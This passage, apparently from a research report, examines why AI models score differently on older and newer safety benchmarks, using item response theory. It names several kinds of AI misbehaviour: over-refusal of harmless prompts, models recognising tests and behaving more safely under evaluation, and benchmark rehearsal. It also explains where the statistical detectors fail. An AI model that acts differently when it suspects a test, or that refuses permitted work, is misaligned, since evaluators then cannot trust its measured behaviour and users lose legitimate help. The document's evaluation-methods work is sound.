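| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1 | 75.0 | +32.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1 | 48.6 | +16.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1 | 53.6 | +31.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0 | 29.3 | +14.3 |

GPT-5.2 ranks first in multiple choice, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first in free text. The effect of format varies so much between models that comparing against an earlier model can't be relied on to remove it. If GPT-5.2 were the earlier model and Opus 4.6 the later one, the vintage gap would appear to grow by 30 points, about as much as in the worked example, even though both groups contained the same questions.

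The experiment can't separate the effect of format from the effect of grading, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while an AI model judged the free-text ones. General leniency in the AI model's grading is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell by 9.2 points in free text. But its grading could still have been more lenient on sycophancy.

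Scoring details can matter as much as the format. Gringras's first account of the experiment, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, put the multiple-choice score on the bias test BBQ at 83.0%. The revised paper puts it at 94.3%, which reduces the difference between formats from 16.2 points to 4.8. In the larger study that includes this experiment, detecting refusals with a keyword list would have changed four of five findings.

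A team can check for these effects by converting a sample of items from each group into the other format and grading all the free-text replies with the same judge. People should also grade some of the replies, since the judge may make the same mistakes consistently. If the gap disappears when both groups share a format and a grader, differences in format and grading can explain it without rehearsal.

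### Blanket refusal

A model that refuses more prompts of every kind will score higher on harmful requests without getting better at recognising harm. Suppose half of the items in the older tests are harmful and half are harmless prompts that look harmful, while the newer tests contain only harmful requests. A model that refuses 50% of all prompts scores 50 on both sets. If its successor refuses 90% of all prompts, it scores 50 on the older tests and 90 on the newer ones. The 40-point gain on the newer tests alone would suggest rehearsal, even though the successor has only become more reluctant to answer. A filter that blocks prompts before they reach the model can produce the same pattern.

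Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared models on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, and on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse. Results on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other, but at between −0.67 and −0.77 with results on OR-Bench-Hard.

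A team can check for over-refusal by pairing harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes and reporting the two results separately. XSTest does this, but Stanford AIMS Lab lists it as saturated, so a team may need harder prompts. In Gringras's study, six leading models refused 30.9% of 375 harmless prompts, and two-thirds of the 375 came from the hard part of OR-Bench.

Honesty tests need an equivalent check. A model could pass Pushback by never changing its answer, so the team should include conversations in which the user correctly objects to the model's first answer.

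### Models that recognise a test

Recognising a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did in the blackmail scenario, could also raise scores on newer tests of famous failures.

In *SayDo*, the benchmark of physical hazards, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they seemed to suspect a test. An obvious hazard could prompt both suspicion and caution, so this doesn't prove that suspicion made the models safer. In one episode, one model reasoned that it was probably in a test and should perhaps refuse, but did the hazardous task anyway.

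More realistic scenarios are a better check. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, modified Petri so that a copy of the model under test criticised each step of a scenario before the model saw it. The auditor, the AI model running the scenario, then revised the step to look more like real use. They measured realism by showing the model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and counting how often it picked the test as more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would pick the test half the time.

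The revisions raised that rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5, so both models could still usually spot the test. Measured misbehaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5. For example, the two Claude models gave in to a sympathetic user who pushed back once.

Not all of this can be attributed to models recognising the tests, because the revisions also changed what the models were asked to do. Harmful requests became subtler and more gradual. Much of GPT-5.5's earlier misbehaviour consisted of drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic versions gave it less reason to take them. A better check would keep the temptation the same and remove only the signs of a test. If recognition explains a gap between older and newer tests, removing those signs should lower scores on the newer tests more than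 on the older ones.

Rehearsal, or training on test-like scenarios, may also teach a model to recognize tests. If it does, realistic versions of the tests would lower the model's score whether rehearsal or recognition explains the gap.

### Item response theory

Most of these checks require new data. A team can also use item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing, to look for unusual patterns in results it already has. To do this, the team needs a table showing which models passed which items.

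The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each AI model one number for its ability, θ, and each item one number for its difficulty, b. The chance that the model passes the item is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

In a safety test, "ability" means a tendency to give the response that the benchmark rewards, whether or not that takes skill. When ability (θ) equals difficulty (b), the chance of passing is 50%. The chance is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the table.

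Stanford AIMS Lab fitted this formula to four-fifths of the 36,450 XSTest responses from 81 AI models and tested it on the rest. The formula gave the passed response a higher chance of passing in about 90% of the test pairs, each made up of one passed and one failed response.

Many researchers add a third number, discrimination (a), which measures how sharply an item separates models of different ability. The formula then uses a × (θ − b) instead of θ − b. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark they studied, so giving every item the same discrimination would have fitted the data worse.

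The same gain in ability raises pass rates less on items a model already usually passes. Under a Rasch model, a one-unit rise in ability takes the chance of passing from 50% to 73% on one item but only from 90% to 96% on an easier one. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined recent AI models that seemed to have improved especially on METR's harder tasks. A Rasch model with a single rising ability reproduced most of that pattern, since the easier tasks had little room left for improvement.

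In the worked example, the later model's rise from 55 to 60 on the older tests corresponds to 0.2 units of ability under the same formula. An improvement of that size should have lifted the score on the newer tests from 58 to roughly 63. The actual score was 92, so general improvement leaves about 29 points unexplained.

### Items that are easier than they should be

Differential item functioning means that an item is easier or harder for one group of test-takers than their overall ability predicts. To look for rehearsal, researchers could compare models trained before a failure became well known with models trained after. They add a term, δ, to the later group's θ − b on each item they want to check. If δ is well above zero, the item is unexpectedly easy for the later models.

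Suppose the formula gives some earlier and later models of the same ability a 50% chance of passing a Pushback item. If the earlier models pass it 50% of the time and the later ones 90%, δ is about 2.2. If rehearsal explains the gap, most Pushback items should have a similar δ, and items about obscure failures should not.

The comparison depends on estimating ability from items that were not rehearsed. In a similar study of programming problems, Meng and colleagues estimated each model's ability from easy and medium problems only, then held that estimate fixed to predict its performance on hard ones. Models released after September 2024 did better on the hard problems than predicted, by about 0.4 units, enough to raise a success rate from 18% to 25%. A safety team could estimate ability from tests of obscure failures, then check whether models do better than predicted on tests of known ones.

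Even if an item is flagged, later models may find Pushback easier for reasons other than practice on the test. Their behavior could have really improved, the format could have changed, or they could have recognized the test. Flags can be common even when practice isn't the obvious cause. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that, on average, 48.3% of the tested items in MGSM, a set of mathematics problems, and 31.8% of those in MMLU differed significantly in difficulty between English and other languages.

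### When most items are rehearsed

The method fails when rehearsed items largely determine the estimate of ability. Suppose a test has ten items, rehearsal adds 2 units to later models' results on each rehearsed item, and nothing else changes. If the estimate of ability rises by roughly the average gain across all ten items, the results are as follows.

| Rehearsed items | Apparent rise in ability | Rehearsed items, compared with prediction | Other items, compared with prediction |
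|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.4 | 1.6 easier | 0.4 harder |
| 8 of 10 | 1.6 | 0.4 easier | 1.6 harder |
| 10 of 10 | 2.0 | No difference | None left |

If two of the ten items are rehearsed, the method correctly identifies them. If eight are rehearsed, it makes the other two look unusual, and a careless team might remove them as faulty. If all ten are rehearsed, the later models look more able. The data can't correct this, because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, as Land and Bikel explain.

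Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran into a similar limit when they tried to detect models that behave differently during a test. They told models to be as cautious as possible, either on every HarmBench item or only on some. They then looked for improbable patterns of passes and failures, using a threshold that would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. This caught at least 80% of the runs in which models were told to be cautious on some items, but only 35% of those in which they were told to be cautious on every item. Comparing each model's ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of the every-item runs.

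An earlier estimate of a model's ability is less useful for detecting rehearsal, because real improvement would also raise later estimates. The team needs outside items that developers have not prepared for. Audit items serve this purpose in school exams.

The small number of models is another limit. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* and found that the estimation methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable results about individual items when the models are few or unevenly spread in ability. An item that every model passes also contributes nothing to the analysis, so the method can't flag an item that every developer has rehearsed successfully.

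### Do the older and newer tests measure the same thing?

So far, we have assumed that each model has a single ability. If safety involves several abilities, a gap may appear because the newer tests measure a different one from the older tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) gives reason to suspect this, because it found that benchmarks for the same capability usually ranked models in similar orders, but benchmarks for the same safety concept often did not.

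Ai2's BenchMIRT, the analysis that separated safety from general reasoning, allows each model to have more than one ability. Ai2 did not specify which benchmarks were supposed to measure which ability. BBQ scores had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and almost none with safety. XSTest scores reflected both abilities. HarmBench scores tracked safety, except on copyright questions, where they tracked reasoning more closely.

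This affects the HELM Safety example, where BBQ was one of only two older tests. A model that reasons well tends to score higher on the older tests for reasons unrelated to safety, which lowers its vintage gap. Better reasoning in a later model could therefore mask some rehearsal on the newer tests.

BenchMIRT correctly predicted whether a model would pass an unseen item 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a prediction based on the model's average on that benchmark. But all of its 100 models were released by March 2025, and Ai2 warns that using a different set of benchmarks could lead it to identify different abilities.

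Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a different structure. They collected results from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, and looked for a smaller number of factors behind the correlations between the benchmarks. Across the 134 models with complete data, one factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

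| Factor | Benchmarks | Relation to refusal strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard running the opposite way | |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | Almost none (0.01) |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | Moderate (0.65) |

An average of the eight benchmarks would therefore depend on how many of them measure each factor. If a team's older tests measured truthfulness and its newer ones measured refusal strictness, a stricter model would show a gap between older and newer tests even if nobody had prepared the model for any of them.

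The three factors are less certain. One version of the test for the number of factors supported only two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that the names only summarise which benchmarks go together. The grouping may also partly reflect how the benchmarks are graded. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight graded by a program that looks for particular strings of text. "Contextual harm" is also an odd label for AdvBench, which consists of plainly harmful requests.

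Other studies have found different results. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found one dominant factor in MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found no reliable common factor in benchmarks for AI agents. The number of abilities a study finds evidently depends on which tests researchers include, so a team should run this analysis on its own domain before interpreting a gap. The team can then compare older and newer tests that track the same ability.

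### Matching explanations to checks

Several of these explanations can be true at once, so a team will usually need more than one check.

| Explanation | Predicted pattern | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Later models do well on familiar forms of the failure and less well on new forms | Private tests of the same failure in different settings, also run on an unprepared model |
| Genuine improvement | Later models do well on the failure in every setting, whatever happens in the rest of the domain | The same private tests, with separate tests for the rest of the domain |
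| Unequal difficulty | Unprepared models also do better on the newer tests | An earlier model with similar strengths |
| Faulty tests | Strong models fail the same older items, and experts accept their answers | Expert review of failed items in both groups |
| Format or grading | The gap shrinks when both groups use one format and one grader | A sample of items in both formats, with some human grading |
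| Blanket refusal | The model also refuses more harmless prompts | Harmless look-alikes, with results reported separately |
| Test recognition | Scores on newer tests fall more when the signs of a test are removed | Realistic versions that keep the same temptation |
| Different abilities | The gap follows reasoning or refusal strictness, even among unprepared models | A comparison of older and newer tests that track the same ability |
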